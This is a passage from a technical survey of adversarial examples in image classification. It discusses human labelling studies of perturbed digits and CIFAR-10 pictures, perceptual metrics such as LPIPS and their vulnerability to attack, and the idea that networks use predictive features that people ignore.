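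Every attack on people so far has been indirect in this way. Reznik and colleagues point out that individual people may have weaknesses of their own that indirect attacks have not revealed. For clear photographs, the evidence leaves a gap between the crocodile conjecture's limit, an L2 size of at most 3.9, and the size of about 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues began to steer people's answers. A search aimed at one person might close this gap, but it would have to work from that person's noisy answers, one picture at a time.

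## Small perturbations that change what people see

A perturbation can stay within a published budget and still change what people call the picture. Robust accuracy does not account for this, because it counts the original label as correct for every picture within the budget. If an attacker turns a 3 into something everyone reads as a 5, a model that still classifies it as a 3 is scored as correct.

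### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail. In both, the attacker starts from a picture x that the model labels correctly and may use only perturbations of size ε or less. As before, h is the model, c is the oracle, and ⊥ is the oracle's label for pictures that people consider impossible to label.

The altered picture x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if

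h(x′) ≠ h(x).

This is the familiar kind, like the panda that became a gibbon. The definition takes for granted that the correct label has stayed the same. The altered picture is an invariance-based adversarial example if

h(x′) = h(x), c(x′) ≠ c(x) and c(x′) ≠ ⊥.

In these cases, a small perturbation changes what people see in the picture, but the model's output stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change. The second definition also needs a perturbation budget, because without one, any ordinary 8 that the model mistakes for a 3 would count as a perturbed 3.

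Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it also misses every change in what the picture shows.

Whether a budget is safe for a given picture depends on the smallest perturbation that gives the picture a different real label:

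ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : c(x + δ) is neither c(x) nor ⊥ }

A permitted perturbation can turn x into a picture of another class if ε is larger than ε*(x), but not if ε is smaller. The threshold ε*(x) differs from picture to picture, while a benchmark uses one ε for all of them.

### Why training beyond ε* forces errors

In the earlier example with inputs between 0 and 1, the oracle labels everything below 0.5 "low" and everything else "high". For the input 0.48, ε* is 0.02. If a trainer makes a model robust around 0.48 with a budget of 0.05, the model must label every input from 0.43 to 0.53 "low", which is wrong for those from 0.50 upwards. Better training can't fix this, because the training objective requires the wrong labels.

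A smaller budget avoids these errors but may leave the model too sensitive. In Goodfellow's example, a handwritten 4 is closer to a 9 (an L2 distance of 2.83) than to a noisy copy of itself (4.8). A model that is robust around the 4 within a budget of 2 could still misclassify the noisy copy, but raising the budget to 4.8 to cover that copy would require the model to classify the 9 as a 4 too.

The L∞ distances in the same figures do not show that L∞ is safer, because they compare only pictures in the collection, while ε* covers every possible picture. The closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, but the picture halfway between them is only 0.38 from each. If people read that picture as one of the two digits, ε* is at most 0.38 for the other.

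### Drawing a new digit within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image collection on which models had become robust to fairly large perturbations. They altered the digits without reference to any model, so they could pay for human labels once and test many models on the same images.

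For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, their software started from a test digit such as an 8. It rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training digits of other classes, and picked the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and tried changing only some of them, since erasing the left side of an 8 may be enough to make a 3. A network trained to generate digits scored the candidates by how plausible they looked as digits of the new class. The successful pictures differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

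In the simpler L∞ version, the software chose a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a picture of a 1, and moved every pixel towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two.

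| Method | L∞ budget | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The L0 attack changed the label in 55% of cases. The figures for the automated attacks may be slightly too high. In the workshop version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues report 55% and 21% in the introduction, but they count 48 and 14 pictures out of 100 in the results, where they apply the 70% rule. The higher figures may include pictures for which the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of people agreed on it.

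The jump from 26% to 88% makes sense given what each budget lets an artist do. MNIST digits are almost entirely white strokes on black. With a budget of 0.3, the artist can draw a new stroke at 30% of full brightness and dim an old one to 70%, so the old digit still dominates. At 0.4, the new stroke can reach 40% and the old one can drop to 60%, which is close enough for a skilful artist to make people read the new shape. At 0.5, the artist could turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

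These new strokes are easy to see, so the study tests whether a perturbation budget preserves labels but doesn't show whether people can miss a change that alters their answer.

### A correct proof about the wrong label

The most robust models did worst on the digits whose label had changed. Among the 21 automatically generated pictures that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave 33% the new human label. An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 92% at that budget gave none of them the new label, because it had learned to keep the original label for everything within 0.3. All five defended models that Tramèr and colleagues tested matched the human labels less often than the ordinary one did, although 21 pictures are too few to rank the models.

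They also tested a certified model from Zhang and colleagues, who had proved in 2019 that it would give at least 87% of MNIST test digits their original label under any perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 pictures altered automatically at that budget. It agreed with people on only 60% of those pictures (63% elsewhere in the paper) and on 12% of the pictures altered by hand.

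The proof is correct. People relabelled 37% of the pictures made automatically and 88% of those made by hand, and the model agreed with them on roughly the rest. When the model kept the original label on a picture that people had relabelled, this counted as robustness under the original labels and as an error under the new ones.

A model can ignore such obvious strokes and still classify ordinary digits well. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns pixels above 50% brightness white and all others black. Ordinary MNIST digits are almost unchanged by this, so accuracy barely drops. But a new stroke at 40% brightness is erased before it reaches the network. This weakness doesn't show up in test accuracy because the test set contains no digits with grey strokes like these.

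Tramèr and colleagues found that training networks to be robust makes them miss more label changes, even with budgets well below those at which people relabel many digits. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 has almost no robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it misses more of the label changes at 0.3 than an ordinary network does. Rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, but the networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less than the ordinary one did.

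### From digits to photographs

Large L2 budgets make it easy to change the label of a photograph whose subject is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 perturbation of 19, well under the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues allowed. Random noise of the same size left the bird perfectly recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. That is about three times the standard budget of 8/255, so the result didn't show whether perturbations within the standard budget could also mislead people.

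Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that small perturbations sometimes change what people see in an image. They had trained more than 200 networks to measure how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. They wanted to know why their extrapolated accuracy levelled off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data.

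Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research group looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures it got wrong, chose one of the ten classes for each and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, was a fourth rater for the attacked pictures.

An attacked picture counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. For about 280 of the invalid pictures (39%), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures "deceptive" and say they clearly depict an object of the wrong class. One picture of a horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid pictures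 showed no clear object. Only the deceptive pictures show that ε* is 8/255 or less, because the definition excludes changes that merely make a picture impossible to label.

The same weakness affects adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the milder attack used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The image keeps the label "horse", so the network learns to ignore the features that make it look like a dog.

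### How far to trust the human score

On average, the three people named the original class for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. Assuming they would also have named the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This estimate has several weaknesses.

- Three raters from one research group are a very small sample. A "majority" that confirmed a deceptive picture could be two people.
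- Nobody showed the raters the other 7,371 pictures. People make some mistakes on any large set, so the assumption of a perfect score there is too favourable.
- The attack was aimed at the network. Bartoldson and colleagues say explicitly that 90.46% doesn't represent how people would do if someone attacked them directly, which could lower their score further.
- Some of the pictures were hard to begin with. People's accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked pictures than on the originals. They must therefore have missed 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether this means percentage points or a quarter of their score. Those misses account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points that separate the estimate from 100%.

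The last point weakens the explanation that invalid attacked images cause the whole shortfall. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are unclear even before an attack. Wrong labels explain few of the invalid images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compares the CIFAR-10 test labels with about 50 human votes per image and finds that the most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of images, or about 80. Even if all of these were among the 727 invalid images, they would explain only a ninth of the total.

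A less formal test also found that perturbations of 8/255 changed the labels people chose. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing two attacked pictures to a lecture audience. Most people labelled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as his model had. Two pictures can't show how common the effect is. The audience also chose from a short list of classes, and Fort was defending his own method against a claim that attackers had broken it.

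None of these viewers was asked whether the picture had been altered. Redgrave and Czajka found that people who were looking for perturbations usually spotted them at 8/255, so people may notice a perturbation of this size even when it changes how they label the picture.

### Why people's score isn't fixed by definition

Under the labelling circle, people scored 100% on both the digits and the photographs, whatever they answered.

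But the definition doesn't determine how often people change their answer within a given pixel budget. People could have kept the original label for every altered digit or for none, but they relabelled about a quarter of the manual digits at 0.3 and nearly nine-tenths at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found changes in a few per cent of the test set. These measurements would be impossible if "people are robust to small perturbations" were true by definition.

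The claim that people withstand perturbations of 8/255 can therefore be tested by experiment, and it is slightly false if "withstand" means keeping the original answer every time. The experiments can't settle whether each changed answer is a human error or a correct reading of a new picture, because that depends on what is taken as the oracle.

### A ceiling on the benchmark

A model that classifies pictures as people do cannot reach perfect robust accuracy if the test set includes invalid pictures. It would label the altered horse a dog, which would be scored as an error. A model could score above the human ceiling only by keeping labels that no longer fit, which means making invariance-based errors.

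Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid pictures:

| | All pictures | Valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's new score is 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273 instead of 10,000. It still trails the human estimate by about 17 percentage points, because people's score rises by almost the same amount. Invalid pictures partly explain why neither people nor the network reach 100%, but not why the network does worse. The comparison is still biased in people's favour, because the attack searched for the network's weaknesses and not for theirs.

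The ceiling also depends on the network, because another network would fail on different attacked pictures, with a different share of invalid ones. An attack on a network that classified pictures exactly as people do would find perturbations that change people's answers, so that network's ceiling could be well below 90%. The match between the human estimate and the level where the extrapolation flattened may therefore be partly a coincidence.

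The 2024 network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 8/255 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. A modified version of that network reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack, and it ranks second. The leaderboard still scores every model against the original labels and has no column restricted to valid pictures.

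Guo later used a new human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 unattacked validation pictures and found that 11.1% had a wrong label. Among the pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the share was 61%. Wrong labels are more common among failures because a model that correctly names a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. Similarly, we can't use the 28% of invalid pictures among the CIFAR-10 network's failures to estimate how common invalid pictures are overall.

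Dropping pictures only from the failures can also make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack counts a network as robust on a picture when it can't change the network's answer, even if some perturbation within the budget would change a person's. Finding those cases requires a search like the one Tramèr and colleagues ran on digits, with people labelling altered pictures on which the model's answer stayed the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looks at much larger perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged, and describes it as an open question whether training against small perturbations gives any protection against these larger ones.

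## Perceptual metrics as a replacement for pixel norms

A perceptual metric is a distance between two pictures that is meant to match how different they look to people. Replacing the pixel norm with a perceptual metric would make human perception an explicit part of the definition of an adversarial example, as a formula that anyone can compute. The argument for this change starts with evidence that pixel norms don't accurately measure how similar pictures look to people.

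### How badly norms fit people's judgements

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and that half of those did so because other papers had. They then tested the assumption that a pixel norm can match human vision. If one does, all the changes that people can only just notice in a given picture should have the same size under that norm.

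Participants saw a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change to it step by step until they could just see the change. They could go back to the original at any time. Each picture had ten kinds of change, which ranged from altering a single colour value to altering the whole picture and included two standard attacks. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed all four attention checks.

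L1 adds up the absolute changes to an image's colour values. The median change that people could just notice in the panda image measured 8,928 for scattered coloured dots and 1,068,581 for the fast gradient sign method. The second figure is 120 times the first, though it averages only about four levels per colour value. L1 therefore failed as a measure of how noticeable a change is, and L0, L2 and L∞ failed similar tests.

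One comparison rules out every other norm as well. If a change moves s colour values by a levels each, its p-norm is

a · s^(1/p)

If a pixel norm matched human perception, people would notice two changes that affect equally many values at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at random places or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the random changes when each value shifted by 62 levels, and those around the eyes at 37. A pixel norm can't account for this difference because it doesn't depend on where the changed values are.

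Another result contradicts the norms' prediction that changing more values makes a change easier to see. People noticed a change to a central square of the panda at 6.5 levels on average, but needed 9.9 levels when the same kind of change covered the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square made the change easier to notice.

Three alternatives to pixel norms failed too. Earth mover's distance measures how much the distribution of pixel values in one picture must shift to match the other's. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The third was the distance between two pictures in the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 network. For the macaw picture, just-noticeable changes had a median size of 1.8 in this layer for scattered dots and 13.6 for an attack by projected gradient descent. This comparison put the third metric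 at a disadvantage, because Sen and colleagues had aimed the attack at Inception V3 itself.

A measure that fails such a strict test can still be a useful approximation. Sen and colleagues also compared how much each measure varied across the just-noticeable pictures, and the pixel 3-norm varied least.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, found a much better fit between one norm and human ratings. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, and 18 people rated the 360 results beside the originals on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the pictures exactly as the ratings did.

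| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that image quality measures should replace them. Their results support this for L∞, but L2 ranked the images better than 13 of the 15 quality measures they tried. It tied with a fourteenth, PSNR, which is L2 on a different scale when images are the same size.

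The results of the two experiments are compatible. Fezza and colleagues' pictures ranged from clean to heavily distorted, and all six attacks add noise, so a measure of the amount of noise should rank the pictures well. Sen and colleagues looked only at the threshold and compared very different kinds of change, such as a patch around the eyes and a veil over the whole picture.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether two pictures that are close under a norm always look alike. According to Sen and colleagues, people in the study sometimes put two altered thumbnails in different categories even though both were equally far from the original under L0, L2 or L∞. This is evidence about how people name pictures, and people notice changes in a normal-sized picture well before they give it a different name.

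### Asking people directly

An attacker could ask people which pictures look alike instead of using a formula. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) built such an attack in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. Their software generates altered pictures and hides those that the network still labels correctly. A person picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the software generates the next set around those choices, without needing a numerical score for how different two pictures look.

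To check whether people agree, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 participants ten source pictures, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five closest to each source. On average, one person's five picks differed from the group's by 0.73 picks, while the five closest under L1 differed by 1.18. Five random picks out of 20 would have differed by 3.75, so L1 did only slightly worse than a typical person.

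The drawback is that this method takes a lot of human labour. In the longest runs, one person made 180 rounds of choices to produce a single adversarial example. Adversarial training attacks every training picture repeatedly, so it needs a substitute for the person.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

The best-known substitute is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares two pictures by what happens inside an image classifier. Each layer of the classifier produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers, one for each pattern, or channel, that the layer responds to. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance as follows:

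1. Run both pictures through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position, rescale the list of numbers so that its L2 length is 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, square the differences and add them up. Average the result over all positions in the layer.
4. Add up the averages of all layers and take the square root.

As a formula, with ĝ for the rescaled lists and w and h for the width and height of layer l,

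d(x, x′) = √( Σ over layers l of (1 / (w_l · h_l)) · Σ over positions of ‖ĝ_l(x) − ĝ_l(x′)‖² )

For example, a network might have a single layer with four positions and two channels. The two pictures might produce the same output at three positions, while at the fourth the original gives (3, 4) and the altered picture gives (4, 3). Rescaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared differences add up to 0.08, the average over four positions is 0.02, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.14. If the altered picture had given (6, 8) instead, rescaling would have produced (0.6, 0.8) again and the distance would be 0. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of patterns at a position but not in their overall strength.

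The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to human choices. These choices come from BAPPS, a dataset that Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. It contains 64×64-pixel patches of photographs with various distortions. People saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. If the metric puts version A at a distance of 0.30 and version B at 0.20, but most people choose A, the fitting lowers the weights of channels that increased A's distance and raises those of channels that separate B from the original.

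Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights from LPIPS because Zhang and colleagues had found that the metric works well without them. Most of its agreement with people must therefore come from features the network learned while classifying photographs. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked people's judgements of adversarial examples better than L2 did.

### The neural perceptual threat model

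Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal definition that uses the true perceptual distance d\*, or how different two pictures look to people. Two pictures are indistinguishable if d\* is no larger than a threshold ε\*. Since nobody can compute d\*, they use LPIPS instead. An altered picture x′ is then an adversarial example for a picture x with label y if

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where f is the classifier and d the LPIPS distance. They call this the neural perceptual threat model. The label still comes from the original picture, so the definition changes how people enter as viewers but still assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label.

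An online study tested how well LPIPS matches human perception. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and a second picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the pictures were identical, participants answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

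LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Each point in the correlation is an average for one attack at one strength, so it doesn't measure how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular picture. But two of the seven attacks optimised adversarial examples within a limit on LPIPS itself, which is a harder test of the metric than random distortions would be.

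Laidlaw and colleagues then used LPIPS to define the budget in adversarial training. They tested the resulting networks on five attacks that none of them had seen in training: L∞, L2, an attack on the JPEG compression of a picture, one that shifts pixels and one that recolours the picture. These are accuracies in per cent on 100 ImageNet classes, with three of the five attacks shown separately:

| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | Shifted pixels | Recolouring | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
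|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The column for all five attacks counts a picture only if every attack on it failed. LPIPS training more than doubled the best score of the other methods but reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that equally visible changes of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel norms. A single pixel budget large enough to cover all five attacks would be too large to train with.

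The last column is less encouraging because the best network classified only 2.4% of pictures correctly within the LPIPS budget that was supposed to represent imperceptible changes.

The gain against unseen attacks is also weak evidence that LPIPS matches human perception. The network in the last row measured LPIPS with its own features, which changed as it trained. Networks trained with AlexNet's features, which matched human judgments best, did worse on ImageNet (25.5% against all five attacks) but better on CIFAR-10 (27.8% compared with 21.9%, against four attacks). If agreement with human judgments produced the robustness, the networks trained with AlexNet's features should have done better on both datasets.

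Letting each network measure its own budget would also spoil any comparison with people, because each network would face a different set of permitted pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their tests by measuring the budget with AlexNet for every network. With a fixed metric, experiments can test whether people keep their answers when a picture changes within a given budget, just as they can with a pixel norm. The claim that they do would become circular again if someone chose the budget for each picture so that people notice nothing, and counted any change of answer as proof that they had noticed.

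### Attacks on the metric itself

A learned metric is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Croce and colleagues tested this on pairs of pictures from which people had already picked the one that looks more like a reference picture. They searched for a perturbation of the reference, of at most 4/255 under L∞, that made the metric rate the other picture as closer.

Two of the metrics came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and DINO, an image model trained without labels. Each model turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the metric compares the directions of two pictures' vectors. The table shows how often the metrics agreed with people on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a newer collection of high-resolution synthetic pictures that differ in pose, colour and shape.

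| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack reversed nearly every choice that the ordinary metrics had got right. Croce and colleagues assumed that people's choices would stay the same with the perturbed references, but didn't test this with people. The assumption is plausible at 4/255 when the two alternatives clearly differ.

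A metric can undermine the definition in two ways. If it assigns a large distance to pictures that look the same to people, the budget excludes changes that an attacker could use unnoticed, and a model looks safer than it is. If it assigns a small distance to pictures that look different, the budget allows obvious changes, perhaps even ones that alter the correct label.

Ordinary CLIP also makes the second mistake. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels until CLIP's numbers for it closely matched those for a photograph. The result was very similar to the photograph by CLIP's measure, but it was noise in which people would recognise nothing. The same procedure with the adversarially trained version produced a picture with recognisable content.

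Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but here it brought the metrics closer to human judgments even on unattacked pictures. Croce and colleagues trained the versions in the table to give a perturbed picture nearly the same numbers as the original. This method requires choosing which perturbations the network should ignore, and they chose all those of up to 4/255 under L∞. The metric's training therefore still relies on the pixel norm that the metric was meant to replace.

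The same happens with an earlier robust metric, LipSim, which Croce and colleagues describe as certified against L2 perturbations. Its network is built so that a change to the input never moves the output by more than the L2 size of that change. In the simplest version, the metric is the straight-line distance between outputs. If a reference picture lies 0.3 from picture A and 0.5 from picture B, any perturbation of the reference with an L2 size below 0.1 keeps the distance to A below 0.4 and the distance to B above 0.4, so A stays closer. The guarantee is still stated in L2, and providing it made LipSim agree much less with people on clean pictures.

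This regress matters less if the pixel norm only has to identify a few changes that everyone accepts as harmless, and the metric extends that judgment to other kinds of change. The adversarially trained CLIP metric in the table gives some support for this. It was trained only against L∞ attacks, but still agreed with people on 70.6% of the NIGHTS pairs under an L2 attack of size 3. But on BAPPS, where the differences between pictures are subtler, the attacked scores were far below 50% even after adversarial training.

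### Why a perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

The lemma of Tramèr and colleagues, that a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, limits what any metric could achieve. In symbols, a distance d is aligned with the oracle c if, for every picture x, every picture x₁ with the same label and every picture x₂ with a different label,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

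Under an aligned distance, a handwritten 4 is closer to every other 4, however sloppy, than to any 9. Pixel norms don't meet this condition. Goodfellow found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, while adding a little noise to a whole 3 changes nearly all 784 pixels and leaves it a 3. L∞, which measures the largest change to any single pixel, does better in his examples with noise. But two 4s by different writers will usually have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, which puts them at an L∞ distance of about 1, further apart than his closest pair of different digits.

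The proof of the lemma shows how to turn an aligned distance into a perfect classifier, and a perfect classifier into an aligned distance.

Suppose we have an aligned distance d. Choose one labelled picture for each class and call the one for class k α_k. To classify a new picture x, find the α_k closest to it and answer k. If the correct label of x is y, then α_y has the same label as x and all the others have different labels. By alignment,

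d(x, α_y) < d(x, α_k) for every k ≠ y

so the closest picture is α_y and the answer is correct.

Conversely, suppose a classifier f always agrees with the oracle. Let d(x, x′) be 0 if f gives both pictures the same label and 1 otherwise. Then two pictures of the same class are at distance 0 and two of different classes are at distance 1, so d is aligned.

The second half of the proof also shows that alignment has little to do with looking alike. This distance is zero between a poodle and a wolfhound if both are labelled "dog". In the series of 100 pictures that turns a cat into a dog, it is as large as possible between the two neighbours on either side of the border, even though nobody can tell them apart. The true perceptual distance d\* separates the two breeds and puts the neighbours close together, so it isn't aligned. A perfect model of how similar pictures look could replace people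 in the part of the definition that depends on whether two pictures look alike, but people would still have to judge the label.

### Is a locally good metric enough?

A defender of perceptual metrics can reply that nobody needs an aligned distance. A threat model never compares a poodle with a wolfhound. It needs only a budget within which the label stays the same:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then c(x′) = c(x)

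This condition is much weaker. In the earlier example with inputs between 0 and 1 and a border at 0.5, ordinary distance isn't aligned, because 0.48 is closer to 0.52 than to 0.10. But a budget of 0.04 is still safe for every input below 0.46 or above 0.54. The nearest-neighbour trick no longer works, because ten labelled digits would determine the labels only of pictures within ε of one of them.

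The reply succeeds against the lemma, but it works equally well for pixel norms, because a small enough L∞ budget also preserves the label of a clear photograph. The advantage of a better metric is that it can permit larger harmless changes, such as a slight shift or recolouring, without permitting harmful ones.

The maximum budget still depends on the picture. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that even the threshold for noticing a change may differ between pictures, though they use one ε for all. Setting the largest label-preserving budget for each picture would bring back the original difficulty. In the example, someone who knows that this budget is 0.03 for the input 0.47 and 0.02 for 0.48 can work out that the border is at 0.50, and so has the same information as the oracle.

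The metric must also hold up against an attacker searching for its mistakes, and a high average correlation with human judgments can't establish that. Even if a metric misjudged only one in a million of the pictures within a CIFAR-10 budget, an attacker would have an astronomical number of mistakes to choose from. Croce and colleagues' results show that an attacker can use gradients to find such mistakes quickly when the metric is an ordinary network. A more relevant test is to attack the metric and then show people the resulting images, as Laidlaw and colleagues partly did with their two LPIPS attacks. Researchers would need to repeat the study whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

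## Vulnerability as a failure to share human invariances

Perturbation budgets and metrics both measure how much an attacker has changed an image. Another approach ignores distance and considers which images a person or a network treats as the same. An attack then succeeds because the network separates two images that people group together. This difference does not have to mean that either the network or human perception is defective.

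Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesize in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that training on labelled photographs gives a network a way of classifying that agrees with the human way on most pictures but not all. Ordinary tests sample typical pictures, so they mostly miss the exceptions that an attacker searches for.

### Two ways to group four pictures

Let s(x) be a system's response to a picture x. Two pictures x and x′ belong to the same cell if s(x) = s(x′). The cells partition the set of all possible pictures. The system's invariances are the changes that keep a picture in its cell.

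For people, s(x) can be the most common answer they give for x under fixed viewing conditions. We can't build cells by grouping pictures that look the same, because a chain of small changes, each unnoticeable, can lead from a cat to a dog and would put both in one cell.

Suppose that pictures of animals vary only in the animal's shape and in a faint pattern. People identify the animal by its shape alone, and a network identifies it by the pattern.

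| | Pattern typical of cats | Pattern typical of dogs |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat shape** | A: people "cat", network "cat" | B: people "cat", network "dog" |
| **Dog shape** | C: people "dog", network "cat" | D: people "dog", network "dog" |

The rows are people's cells and the columns are the network's. If all ordinary photographs are of type A or D, people and the network always agree on them, so no test on them can reveal that the two use different clues.

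If an attacker changes A into B, people still answer "cat" but the network switches to another class. By people's partition, the network is wrong because nothing relevant has changed, while by the network's partition, people have missed a change of class. If the attacker changes A into C, people switch to "dog" but the network keeps its answer. By people's partition, the network has missed a real change, while by the network's partition, people have reacted to an irrelevant one.

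*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that even the type of mistake depends on the starting point. Picture B is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if the attacker started from A, because only the network's label changed. It is invariance-based if the attacker started from D and altered the shape, because only people's label changed.

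This symmetry disappears once the attacker can make only small changes to the pixels. The attacker can still turn A into B, using a faint perturbation that people ignore, but can't make the larger change from A to C that the network is insensitive to. Under a measure that counted faint patterns as large changes and new shapes as small ones, people would be the vulnerable system.

### Predictive features that people don't use

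A network may rely on a faint pattern simply because the pattern predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it remains so under the worst permitted perturbation:

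E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature.

For example, suppose that shape takes the value 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of photographs. A faint pattern takes the value 0.01 or −0.01 and matches in 99%. The attacker can shift either value by 0.02. After scaling the pattern up by a factor of 100, so that its variance is 1, the figures are:

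| Feature | Matches the label | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Faint pattern | 99% | 0.98 | −1.02 |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it favours the pattern. Under attack, the pattern points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They gave each training picture a new label, for example changing "cat" to "dog", and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks like nearly unchanged pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

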